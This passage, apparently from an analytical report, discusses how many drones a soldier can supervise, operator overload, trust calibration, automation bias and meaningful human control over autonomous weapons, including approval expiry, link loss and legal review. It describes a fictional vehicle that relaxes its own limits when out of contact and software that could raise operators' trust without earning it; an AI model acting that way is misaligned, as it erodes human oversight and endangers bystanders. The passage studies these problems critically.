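The order in which he responds also matters. Suppose three aircraft need his attention at once, for 30, 10 and 5 seconds. If he takes them in that order, they wait 0, 30 and 40 seconds, or 70 in total. If he takes the shortest job first, they wait 0, 5 and 15 seconds, or 20 in total. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* compared scheduling rules in a simulated survey of an area, and the robots covered ground much faster under its preferred rule than under first come, first served. Shortest first would still be a bad rule for the platoon if the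 30-second job were replacing the relay.

The same work found that the maximum team size is always at least as large as the fan-out estimate, which seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell. This is probably because the work relied on mathematics and simulation, while Cummings and Mitchell's biggest loss came from real people failing to notice things.

When aircraft share tasks, the soldier's interactions with each one take longer. Before he moves B to the relay point, he has to consider what happens to the road, so each new aircraft can add to the time he spends on the others.

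For infantry, the estimate's most serious omission is that the operator may be under fire. If he can give the aircraft only a third of his time, the basic estimate of seven falls to two, one fewer than the platoon has. Even that assumes he can spread his attention evenly. If he has to lie in a ditch for two minutes, every aircraft will have passed its 90 seconds when he looks at the screen again, and he will have to attend to them all at once.

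### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the last field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and directed air and ground vehicles at an urban training site. He gave most orders as plays, such as surveying a building, and software could choose the vehicles for each play.

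The study estimated his workload as follows:

1. A chest strap recorded his heart rate, breathing and posture. A microphone recorded his speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room.
2. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of four kinds of workload: thinking, listening, speaking and physical effort.
3. A model supplied a fifth kind, visual workload, because the headset had no eye tracker.
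4. Software combined all five into a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

Only two people served as commander. Both had helped develop the system and normally used it for three to eight hours a week. The study has data from 12 of their shifts, eight at the training site and four in a hotel conference room, where the team used only simulated vehicles because of rain.

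Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) showed overload. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates. At one estimate every five seconds, the 377 estimates represent about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts.

The overload came mostly in a few difficult periods. On 16 November, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while distinguished visitors watched, and 16.2% of the estimates showed overload. The longest unbroken spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when the radio network kept failing as the commander tried to get orders through to simulated vehicles. Adams says in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that such spells last only a few minutes and that sustained overload would be the real danger. But four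 minutes is a large part of the mission for a platoon that needs ten minutes to cross open ground.

The number of vehicles seems to have mattered less than how much the commander had to do by hand. His workload rose while he prepared a play and dropped once he had issued it, and launching a ready-made mission plan hardly raised it. Vehicles could also arrange their own replacements when their batteries ran low. But one commander felt "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles. He had to pick the simulated aircraft one by one, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. At another point, the positions on his display were at least half a minute out of date.

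In the last shift, both commanders worked together, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area. The one wearing sensors never reached overload and said sharing the work had helped. The other felt busier than usual because of the extra talking.

### What the Adams study does not show about infantry

In the three shifts that the study describes in detail, a commander working alone used more than 100 vehicles only when some of them were simulated. During the visitors' shift, for example, he used 103 different vehicles over two hours, but only 91 real ones were available.

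The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for accidents and walked among the aircraft to reactivate those that the exercise had counted as disabled. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which had a commander who planned the mission, an operator who directed the swarm, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. Even when one person gives the vehicles their orders, a platoon would therefore still have to find people for the other jobs.

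Several measurements were weak. The noise meter failed during every shift, speech data were missing from some shifts, and the neural networks came from earlier work on supervising a single simulated aircraft. Stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. The missing visual measurement matters most, because a commander who follows dozens of vehicles on a display relies heavily on sight.

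The study also measured the commanders' workload, which is different from how well they judged what they saw. Printed tags stood in for people and objects, so the vehicles could identify them easily. Adams and colleagues expect that less certain identification, or live video, could add to the workload. The commander worked on the second floor of a concrete-block building, was not under fire and had no squad to lead, so his results give very little indication of how many vehicles a corporal could supervise in a firefight.

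Workload is even lower in calmer civilian work. The *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), which involved the drone-delivery company Wing, compared trials with 10 and 24 drones. The average workload was virtually the same in all of them, and the estimates never came near the overload threshold. This suggests that adding drones barely increases the operator's workload when the flights require little attention, but it doesn't show what happens when they all require attention at once.

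### When the number of vehicles changes

A fixed limit is also hard to apply because the number of aircraft changes as they break down, land for batteries and come back. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how these changes affect the person watching. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones crossing a map. The drones had four colours, and one drone vanished in each clip. The participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

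The first study had 16 participants and used between 4 and 20 drones. The number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. The second study had 18 participants and used between 8 and 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. Hunt and colleagues compared each result with those from clips in which the number had stayed the same.

People generally reported the same or a lower workload than in those clips after a small increase in the number of drones, and the same or a higher one after a small decrease, as if they still felt some of the earlier effort. With 12 drones on the screen, the task tended to feel harder to someone who had just watched 14 than to someone who had just watched 10. Small changes had little effect on accuracy. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

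Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, but the differences shrank instead. They attribute this to a mental "reset" caused by the shock of a large jump. Some participants described large jumps as surprising or stressful, but the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and it needs a separate test.

The practical advice is to add vehicles a few at a time and, where possible, to remove several at once. A neighbouring unit handing over six aircraft, for example, can pass them on in pairs with little extra effort. But the effects were modest, the participants worked online, and spotting a missing dot is a small part of supervision. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of the monitoring and that operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, neither of which the experiment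 tested.

### Single vehicles, groups or exceptions

An operator can direct each vehicle separately, give one order to a group, or let the software run the plan and step in only when something goes wrong.

| What he supervises | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single vehicles | He knows what each one is doing | Every vehicle adds work |
| Groups | One order covers many vehicles | A fault in one vehicle needs separate attention |
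| Exceptions only | He is free for other work most of the time | He may not understand the situation when the alert comes |

The fan-out formula can be applied to groups of vehicles as well as to single vehicles. If a group needs one 15-second order every 90 seconds, the soldier could in theory supervise seven groups of any size. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) gives an example of group control in which the user draws on a touchscreen to show how a swarm of ground vehicles should spread over an area, and the vehicles arrange themselves to match.

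Supervising vehicles as a group saves effort until one gets stuck. The soldier then has to find that vehicle, learn what it was doing and decide whether the others can manage without it. Hunt and colleagues note that summary displays can reduce workload, but that operators often still need to see individual vehicles to diagnose faults. A platoon's display should therefore show the group first and let the soldier view a single aircraft when needed.

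Supervising exceptions lengthens neglect time, so it seems the best way to raise fan-out. But Cummings and Mitchell's estimate fell by 36%, even in a highly automated system of this kind, once they counted the time operators took to notice problems. People can lose track of a situation from boredom as well as overwork. A soldier who has had nothing to do for 20 minutes may need a long time to understand an alert about A, and by then C may be out of battery.

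Someone also has to decide what counts as an exception. If C sends an alert every time its signal dips, the soldier will soon ignore the alerts, but if it waits until the link has failed completely, he can no longer prevent the gap. For the platoon, reporting only exceptions suits routine matters such as battery swaps and spacing between aircraft, while a change that leaves the bridge or the road unwatched should always go to the leader.

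### Relying on the system as much as it deserves

How much a soldier can safely leave to software depends on how reliable it is and whether he judges that reliability correctly. Trust calibration means matching how much one relies on a system to how reliable it is. A leader wastes time he needs for his soldiers if he checks every step of a planner that is almost never wrong, but if he stops checking one that is often wrong, he will eventually send an aircraft to the wrong place.

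A leader needs to know when the planner tends to fail, for instance when its map is old or the radio link is weak, as well as how often it fails. Suppose the planner makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are good, and the leader accepts 80 at random. His acceptance rate matches the planner's reliability, but he will accept about 64 good suggestions and 16 of the 20 bad ones.

Researchers can measure how much people say they trust a system and predict how that changes. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors. The participants could make the formation narrower, which improved detection, or wider, which sped up the search. They reported changes in their trust in steps of 5% and solved subtraction problems on the side. In simplified form, the resulting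 model is:

> trust at the next moment = *a* × trust now + *b* × recent performance + *c*

The values of *a*, *b* and *c* depend on whether the robots have recently been finding survivors faster or slower than the person would expect from the session so far. Trust can therefore fall faster than it rises. Williams and colleagues sorted the participants into three groups. About 59% were "ambivalent", meaning their trust rose and fell in roughly similar ways. Another 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8% were "optimistic", slow to lose trust and quick to regain it. The optimistic group contained only about four people, so the share among soldiers could be very different. Predictions based on these groups had a smaller maximum error than predictions from a single model for everyone.

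The model can estimate that a person's trust has dropped to 40%, but not whether that trust is well calibrated or too low. To check, someone has to record which suggestions the operator accepted and establish which were right. A platoon could do this after training by comparing the planner's log with what happened on the ground.

Williams and colleagues hope that a future system will "guide the human supervisor's trust towards an appropriate equilibrium". This could help an operator who ignores good advice, but somebody would have to decide how much trust is appropriate. Software that raises an operator's trust in it without becoming more reliable would make his judgement worse. It would be safer to show him how often the planner has been right in similar conditions and let him decide how much to trust it.

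### Signs of overload

Late responses are the easiest sign to measure, because the software can record the time between an alert and the soldier's first action. If he normally answers within five seconds and now takes 30, he is either overloaded or busy with something more urgent, and either way he can't take on another aircraft. A missed routine report can mean the same thing. In the Adams study, one commander was distracted and missed a scheduled workload rating when his estimated workload was high.

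Unread alerts show that messages are arriving faster than the supervisor can deal with them. The time the oldest important alert has waited is a more useful measure than the number unread, since ten notes about normal battery levels matter less than one about a failed relay. The software should also combine alerts that have the same cause, so that a failed relay produces one message instead of three.

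Approval by habit is harder to detect because the operator appears quick and cooperative. If the planner describes a relay swap in 40 words and the leader approves it after one second, he hasn't read it. A long run of approvals is weaker evidence of habit, because the suggestions may all have been good. In training, instructors can insert a few wrong suggestions and count how many he accepts. The habit is far more dangerous when a suggestion concerns a weapon.

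Asking operators may not be a reliable way to detect overload. The two commanders rated their own workload at an average of 33 on a 100-point scale, while the sensor-based estimate was about 47. During one period of overload, a commander rated his workload at 39 when the estimate was 61. Either figure could be wrong, and stress may have raised the estimate, but the gap is a reason not to rely on self-reports alone.

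Sensors may eventually help by estimating a soldier's workload. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) describes a method for estimating part of a person's workload from speech, using recordings made under low, normal and excessive workload. Soldiers already wear radio microphones, but shouting and gunfire would make estimation much harder than in a laboratory. Adams and colleagues also cite laboratory work in which overall performance improved when a system adjusted its autonomy to the operator's estimated workload. That work depended on knowing the person's tasks in advance, which nobody can do for a soldier in combat.

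When the signs of overload appear, the simplest remedy is to give the soldier less to do. The software can hold back routine messages, another soldier can take over an aircraft, or B can fly home, leaving the road unwatched. The leader should decide before the crossing which of these to try first, because an overloaded soldier will also struggle to make that choice.

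## Placing human decisions over the use of weapons

If a soldier approves a bad relay swap out of habit, the platoon loses its view of a road, but if he approves an attack out of habit, the wrong people may die. Suppose that halfway across the field, A's camera shows four men beside the bridge, carrying something long. A is unarmed, but the company, the larger unit the platoon belongs to, has an armed aircraft, D, and the planner can send it A's picture.

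An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Whether D counts as one depends more on its settings than on its hardware. It counts if the company commander gives it an area and a target description and lets it find targets itself, but not if he approves each target.

### Five places to decide

People can make decisions about D's weapon at five points, and each calls for different knowledge.

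| Decision | What the person must know | How the control becomes nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the mission and its limits | What the vehicles can recognise, and where civilians and friendly troops are | The limits are so broad that almost anything fits them |
| Approving one target | What it is, who is nearby and how old the picture is | He sees only a symbol and a button |
| Approving a class of target in a fixed area and time | How often the software mistakes other things for that class, and who may enter the area | Conditions change, or people keep extending the area and the time |
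| Vetoing | That an action is about to begin, and why | The time runs out before he can finish checking |
| Aborting | Where the vehicle is, and whether it received the order | The picture is late or the link is down |

The person who approves a single target makes the most specific decision, often with very little time. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a ground vehicle whose software reports with 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That number describes how well the object fits the software's model of a truck. The enemy may be using cardboard cut-outs to fool the software, or fog may be making every vehicle look like a truck, so the commander also has to know the conditions.

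Approving a class of target saves the commander more attention, but the risk grows with the area and time the approval covers. Suppose the commander lets D attack military trucks on the road for an hour, during which 40 farm trucks pass. The software mistakes one farm truck in 200 for a military one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or 18%. Over three hours, with 120 farm trucks, it is 45%. A commander who extends the approval because nothing has gone wrong so far takes on a new and larger risk.

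An abort order has to arrive before the weapon strikes. If the picture is four seconds old, the commander takes three seconds to react and the order takes two to arrive, the order can't take account of anything that happened in the last nine seconds, such as somebody walking round the corner.

### Six requests a minute

Suppose the planner sends the commander six requests a minute, and each takes 30 seconds to check properly. He can check two a minute, so four go unchecked every minute and 40 after ten minutes. In general, with *r* requests a minute and *c* seconds for each check, he leaves *r* − 60/*c* unchecked a minute whenever that number is above zero. Even at 20 seconds a check, he would still leave three unchecked every minute. Three people who did nothing else could just keep up at 30 seconds a check, provided the requests arrived evenly.

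The default determines what happens to the other four. If D needs approval, it does nothing when the commander doesn't respond. If it needs only the absence of a veto, it goes ahead four times a minute without anyone having checked. A veto that expires after ten seconds is worse still, since the commander can't finish even one proper check in that time.

He could also give each request ten seconds, a third of the time it needs. The log would then show six human approvals a minute, which looks better than two approvals and four lapsed requests, but he would have checked none of the six properly. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about civil disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing the practical conditions for interrupting or disagreeing. A system that represented human control accurately would limit requests to the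 number people can check and show the commander how many it is holding back.

### When one decision covers a group

UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, rightly stresses that human decision makers ultimately direct swarms and may give them several kinds of command. But a command does not fully determine what a particular vehicle does. The operator of a single armed drone usually knows which aircraft will act and what it can see. In a swarm, coordination software can change both after the operator has decided.

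The planner also determines what the commander looks at. Longo describes what operators see as already filtered, combined, scored and prioritised. If A's software labels the men at the bridge as armed, the planner may put them at the top of the commander's list with a red symbol, and he may never see a less certain reading of the same picture. The order of the list also matters, because he will check the first two requests carefully and the rest in a hurry. Decisions about force therefore start with an unarmed aircraft and a ranking formula that nobody thought of as part of a weapon.

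Agreement among vehicles can also mislead the person deciding whether to use a weapon. Suppose each aircraft mislabels an unarmed man as armed one time in 100. If three aircraft look independently and make unrelated errors, all three will be wrong together one time in a million. If two of them copy the third's label, the screen still shows three confirmations, but all three will be wrong one time in 100. A display should therefore count only separate observations.

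One approval may also apply to several vehicles. In the earlier example, two supply aircraft that lost contact with each other both flew to the same squad, which wasted a delivery. Two armed aircraft that divide tasks by the same rule may likewise both attack if they lose contact and both have the commander's approval, even though he judged the danger to people nearby for only one attack.

The planner can also reassign a task after the commander has decided. Suppose he approves D because it has a good camera and a small warhead. D's battery then runs low, and the planner gives the task to E, which has a poorer camera and a larger warhead. The planner's table records an ordinary reassignment with a slightly lower score, but the commander faces a different decision because the facts that persuaded him no longer hold.

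A fairly simple remedy for both problems is to make each approval valid only once, for one vehicle, one target and one place, with an expiry time. The planner must request a new approval to change any of these. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes collaborative autonomy attractive, but only for weapons. B can still take over the relay without approval.

The UNIDIR study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found that the behavior of a group as a whole is harder to predict than that of its individual vehicles. In 2019, academic swarm research and military swarm projects still had little to do with each other. A commander who can't predict what the group will do can at least limit what it can do. A limit such as "no more than one armed aircraft inside this boundary" holds however the vehicles divide the work, as long as each one can enforce it without the others.

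### Why people approve wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes the related problem of over-trust, in which operators are so confident in a machine that they miss its errors.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in 1999, using students in a simulated flight task. Some students watched the gauges alone, and others also had a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer caught about 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it caught 97% of those events. Students with the computer also followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were reliable.

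An experiment closer to the commander's job suggests that the kind of help software gives matters. In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman gave 18 people a simulated command task that involved choosing targets. Some versions of the software recommended a decision and others only organised the information. When the software was fairly reliable, its occasional mistakes did more harm in the versions that made recommendations. This is a problem for designers because a good record leads people to stop checking the software. It is also a reason to show the commander A's picture and its age before any recommended action.

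Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it most. Those who knew nothing were warier, and reliance levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course may therefore leave soldiers with the level of knowledge at which people are most likely to over-rely on AI.

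None of these people were under fire, and most were not soldiers, so the percentages may not carry over to combat, though the direction of the effect probably does. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. Because teams are also prone to the bias, having a second person look at the same screen is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

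It is less clear who is to blame when this happens. Devitt writes that a commander who gives in to automation bias when using force has abdicated his duty. In the same chapter, she describes soldiers who are not responsible because their small role in a complicated system has deprived them of awareness and choice. The two passages are hard to reconcile, since a system that sends six requests a minute can easily deprive a commander of both. Longo warns that without explicit rules about who answers for what, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the machine. He uses the established term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

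### Approving every attack

According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the British campaign group Article 36 put "meaningful human control" over individual attacks at the centre of the debate. Some scholars, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that an operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. On this view, the commander would look at the four men at the bridge shortly before D acted and decide about those particular men.

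Critics reply that this throws away the main benefit of autonomy. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* points out that human thinking can be the slow part of targeting, and that a weapon that waits for an operator's authorisation can't avoid that delay. This is persuasive when a missile will hit a ship in a few seconds, but much less so at the bridge, where the platoon may have minutes and a wrong answer could kill four men with fishing rods. If too many requests are slowing approval, the company can also make fewer of them.

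Others doubt that approval makes attacks safer. The automation-bias experiments give them some support, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot could hold its fire longer than a frightened soldier because it doesn't need to protect itself. But even a poor check catches some errors. If the software proposes 100 targets and five are wrong, a person who follows wrong advice 65% of the time, like Skitka's students, stops one or two of the five. The main danger is that everyone else relaxes because a person is checking, and puts software into service that gets ten targets wrong. The same person then stops three or four, and six or seven wrong attacks get through, more than if the first software had been used with no check.

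### Control spread across the organisation

In many ordinary attacks today, the person who releases the weapon decides very little. Merel Ekelhof, who also co-wrote the UNIDIR swarm study, describes such a case in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. An F-16 pilot flies on a cloudy, rainy night to attack a military compound with a satellite-guided bomb. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already examined and approved the target, which the pilot typically never sees. The bomb's computer suggests when to release it, and he presses the switch. He does not gather intelligence about the compound or analyse whether the attack is lawful.

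Ekelhof thinks that whether pressing that switch is meaningful human control is probably the wrong question, because several people made the important decisions at several earlier points. She would ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. In a longer article, *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) likewise argues that any analysis should start from how armed forces actually choose targets. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) argues from the same practice that using autonomous weapons could be lawful in many situations if people follow steps like NATO's and still decide when and how to use each weapon.

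This describes a planned air attack well, because the compound doesn't move and a staff has had time to study it. But a platoon's targets appear suddenly, and its leader has no lawyer beside him in the field. Ekelhof notes that the pilot's role can be very different when a target appears without warning, so her account allows for the person on the spot to do more, though it doesn't specify how much more.

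Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that it is too permissive to treat control at the planning stage as enough. They also doubt that one formula can suit every weapon and use, since most are either too loose or too strict. That seems right, and the five decision points can be combined to suit the weapon and its use. An aircraft that only intercepts other drones over an empty field might operate under a class approval, but one that might attack people near a village should not.

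### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

Two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), give a more precise account of what all these decisions should achieve. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* sets two conditions and applies them to the whole arrangement of people and machines, so a person near the trigger is neither always necessary nor always enough.

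Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts behind them. Whether it does depends on what it would have done if the facts had been different. Suppose the four men do have rifles and D attacks them. If D would also have attacked them for carrying fishing rods, it got the right answer without tracking the reason for the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which worked well until it was shown a husky in the snow.

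The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold that person responsible for it. If programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will use it sensibly, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition, even though everybody has acted in good faith.

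A mixed fleet makes this gap easier to fall into. D's maker knows when its camera fails, the planner's maker knows when tasks move, and the company commander, who answers for the result, may know neither. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take over a list from Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a commander must consider before using even one kind of autonomous weapon:

- its range, accuracy and power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians are present
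- whether it can follow the law in that particular place
- whether the situation calls for closer supervision
- whether his staff can switch it off at once
- whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over
- how well its operators are trained

They use this list against Roorda, arguing that following the official procedure doesn't show that a busy commander has understood all six points. With three types of armed vehicle, the commander has to go through most of the list three times, and then ask what happens when the planner swaps the vehicles.

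The account implies that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have full control over it, an uncomfortable consequence that its authors accept. The commander's control makes him responsible for the attack but does not make the attack right.

The conditions are more useful for identifying failures than for confirming success. They don't specify how reliably a system must respond to the facts, or whose reasons count when a commander and a lawmaker disagree. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that robots of the time couldn't meet the tracking condition if they started attacks unsupervised in a changing environment. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, but one of their examples, telling an uninvolved civilian from one who appears to have joined the fighting, requires more than a clearer image.

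### Deciding in advance

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They think constant supervision is slow and relies on radio links the enemy will attack. Under their proposal, the commander would state his intent and the limits, and the machine would work out how to achieve it, much as a good subordinate does under mission command.

Hepworth and colleagues base their proposal on an analogy, and they concede that part of it fails. A commander can become confident in a machine, but the machine can't trust the commander. A human subordinate can also notice that an order no longer makes sense, refuse it, and answer for that choice in court. A machine can do none of these things. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human responsibility always exists, because people decided to use the machine. But that chain may not include anyone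 who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. Moving accountability up to the whole unit, as they suggest, could make such a person harder to find.

Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 with a more specific idea, the advance control directive. She took the idea from medicine, where people write down which treatments they want in case they later can't decide for themselves. A commander would sign a similar document before sending a machine somewhere he can't supervise it. It would describe the machine, the conditions it can work in, the missions he authorises, the legal rules, his goals and how much risk he accepts. It would also state who is responsible for what, how to recover the machine if it is damaged, and which records it must keep.

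The commander's preparation matters more than his signature. He would work through simulations with lawyers and technical experts, who would slow down the simulations of fast systems until he could follow each decision and speed up those of slow systems to keep his interest. For a swarm, they would run many simulated missions at high speed and show him how much the results varied. This gives him time to think, which no one has during a firefight. The platoon leader would also learn beforehand what D may do near his soldiers.

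Devitt acknowledges that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways that nobody discussed, and she warns that combat is at least as confusing. She hopes that acceptable plans may be possible for a limited set of functions. Another weakness of her model is that a relative or a doctor usually interprets a patient's directive at the bedside, while D would have only its software. Devitt doesn't claim that a directive makes an autonomous weapon acceptable, but she argues that people who judge such a weapon justified in a particular case should have to write down why.

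### The objection in principle

Some people think no directive could be good enough, because it is wrong in itself to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report this view, and the Holy See is among those who have expressed it. Better cameras and lower error rates don't answer the objection, because even when a machine correctly picks out enemy soldiers by itself, no person has considered whether those soldiers should die.

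Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of responsibility in which people who give a decision to a machine don't automatically stop being responsible for it, just as someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. This answers the worry that nobody will be responsible, but someone who objects to autonomous weapons in principle can accept it and still say that the men deserved a human judgement. Defenders of these weapons can point out that the F-16 pilot doesn't consider the people in the compound either, though somebody did approve the compound as a target and knew roughly who was in it.

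No experiment can settle this disagreement, but distinguishing between people and objects as targets narrows it in practice. Devitt reports that the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and effective supervision of the others. A small unit could apply the same distinction without resolving the philosophical question, by never approving a class of targets that includes people. The objection is much weaker when the targets are missiles or uncrewed drones, though falling wreckage can still hit people.

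### When the link fails after approval

Suppose the commander approves an attack by D on a military truck at the bridge. D needs four minutes to get there, and after one minute his link to D goes down. He still receives A's picture, and in the third minute he sees a family walk up to the truck. He would call D back, but he can't do so without the link.

Hepworth and colleagues tell a fictional story about an unarmed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. Its commander wants to hear about any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the way and the detour would add 7%, but the vehicle is in a radio dead zone and can't reach the commander. It takes the detour anyway, because the purpose of the journey is to save a life, and the commander approves afterwards. This seems reasonable for an ambulance, which can turn round if the commander says no. Approval after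 an attack is no use, so a rule that lets a machine relax its limits when it loses contact should not apply to weapons.

D flies for three more minutes after anyone can call it back, and if the truck has moved, its software may search for it, selecting a target without human approval. D's defenders can again point to the F-16, whose pilot can't call back a bomb either, and every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can change the result. But the bomb soon lands, on coordinates that people chose.

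An approval also gets staler by the minute. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any minute that something happens which would make the commander change his mind. The chance that his approval is out of date after *t* minutes is then

> 1 − 0.95ᵗ

The chance is 5% after one minute, 19% after four and 40% after ten. If he will accept a 10% chance, the approval should expire after about two minutes, so D's would expire halfway there. The 5% is invented and might be far higher on a busy road, but whoever sets the expiry time has to choose such a figure.

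The positions lead to different answers here. On Asaro's view, the commander did decide about this truck, though four minutes before the attack and without seeing the family. For Ekelhof, much would depend on how well the people involved had planned for a lost link. Under the tracking condition, D is out of control from the moment the link fails unless it would notice the family and hold back. A directive of Devitt's kind could allow D to continue or forbid it, so people would still have to decide which, but at an earlier and calmer moment.

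For a small unit, the sensible default is that losing the link cancels the approval. D keeps its weapon locked and flies home by a route that avoids the platoon and the school. The commander might allow an exception for a fixed object with nobody near it and a flight of about a minute, if he says so when he approves the attack and D may not choose another target. The default has a serious drawback, because an enemy who learns of it can stop D with a jammer. If the platoon is relying on D to stop an attack, soldiers may die because it turned back. An army that relaxes the rule for this reason should say openly that it is accepting more risk to bystanders.

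Coordination can also lead two systems to attack the same target. If D loses contact, the planner may ask the commander to approve E for D's target while D is still on its way with a valid approval. Network engineers face the same problem when two machines could change one file, and they solve it with a lease, a permission that expires at a time recorded on both machines. E's approval should likewise start no sooner than a few seconds after D's expires, to allow for differences between their clocks.

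Approval should depend on the link to a person. A group like DARPA's CODE aircraft can lose contact with its commander and still coordinate well, and the aircraft may detect no fault. If D's software counts messages from E as contact, D's approval will not lapse when the link to the commander is lost.

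## Checking the system against law and policy

An attack can be unlawful even if the commander approves it in time, with a working link and a clear picture. Lawyers therefore have to check D against international humanitarian law before an army adopts it, and the company commander has to apply the same law to every attack he approves. This law limits how armies fight, whoever started the war. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the treaty but treats its basic duties as binding.

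### The attacker's duties

Distinction means attacking only military targets. These are enemy fighters, and objects that contribute to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. An attacker may not target civilians except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting, or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

Being armed does not by itself make a person a lawful target. The four men at the bridge might carry rifles because they are enemy soldiers, village police or shepherds afraid of thieves, and the label "armed" doesn't show which. In case of doubt, the protocol requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian, and the Pentagon's law of war manual adopted a similar presumption in 2023. Neither document gives a percentage, so an engineer who sets D to report a target at 90% confidence is making a legal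 judgement, perhaps without realising it.

When civilians are near a military target, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law sets no numerical ratio between the two, so planning software that weighs them needs one that a person has chosen. The advantage can also change within minutes. Destroying a truck armed with a machine gun may save lives while the platoon is in the open, but achieve little once the last squad has reached the trees.

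Lawyers judge the commander by what he could reasonably expect from the information he had, so whether an attack killed civilians doesn't by itself determine whether it was lawful.

Precautions are practical steps that reduce mistakes and harm. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and warn them when circumstances permit. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

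Unmanned aircraft make more precautions feasible. If A can take a closer look within 30 seconds at no risk to the platoon, a commander who attacks without that look can hardly claim he did everything feasible. Software can also help with simpler checks. Targeting experts in a Bloomberg report reprinted by NDTV hope it could compare a target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. The same report says the Pentagon is investigating a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children.

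When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack falls only on people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. Once the link to D fails, the commander no longer has that possibility. On the British reading, there may then be nobody with a duty to call D back when a family walks up to the truck. A reviewer should therefore establish who can stop the weapon at each point of its flight, and treat any period when nobody can as a risk that whoever approves the attack must justify beforehand.

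### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. No international body checks these reviews, and states don't have to publish them. The United States has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974, before the protocol existed.

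A typical review covers four questions:

1. Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon outright, as one does for lasers designed to blind people?
2. Does it cause unnecessary suffering?
3. Can its users aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects?
4. Under what conditions would its use be lawful?

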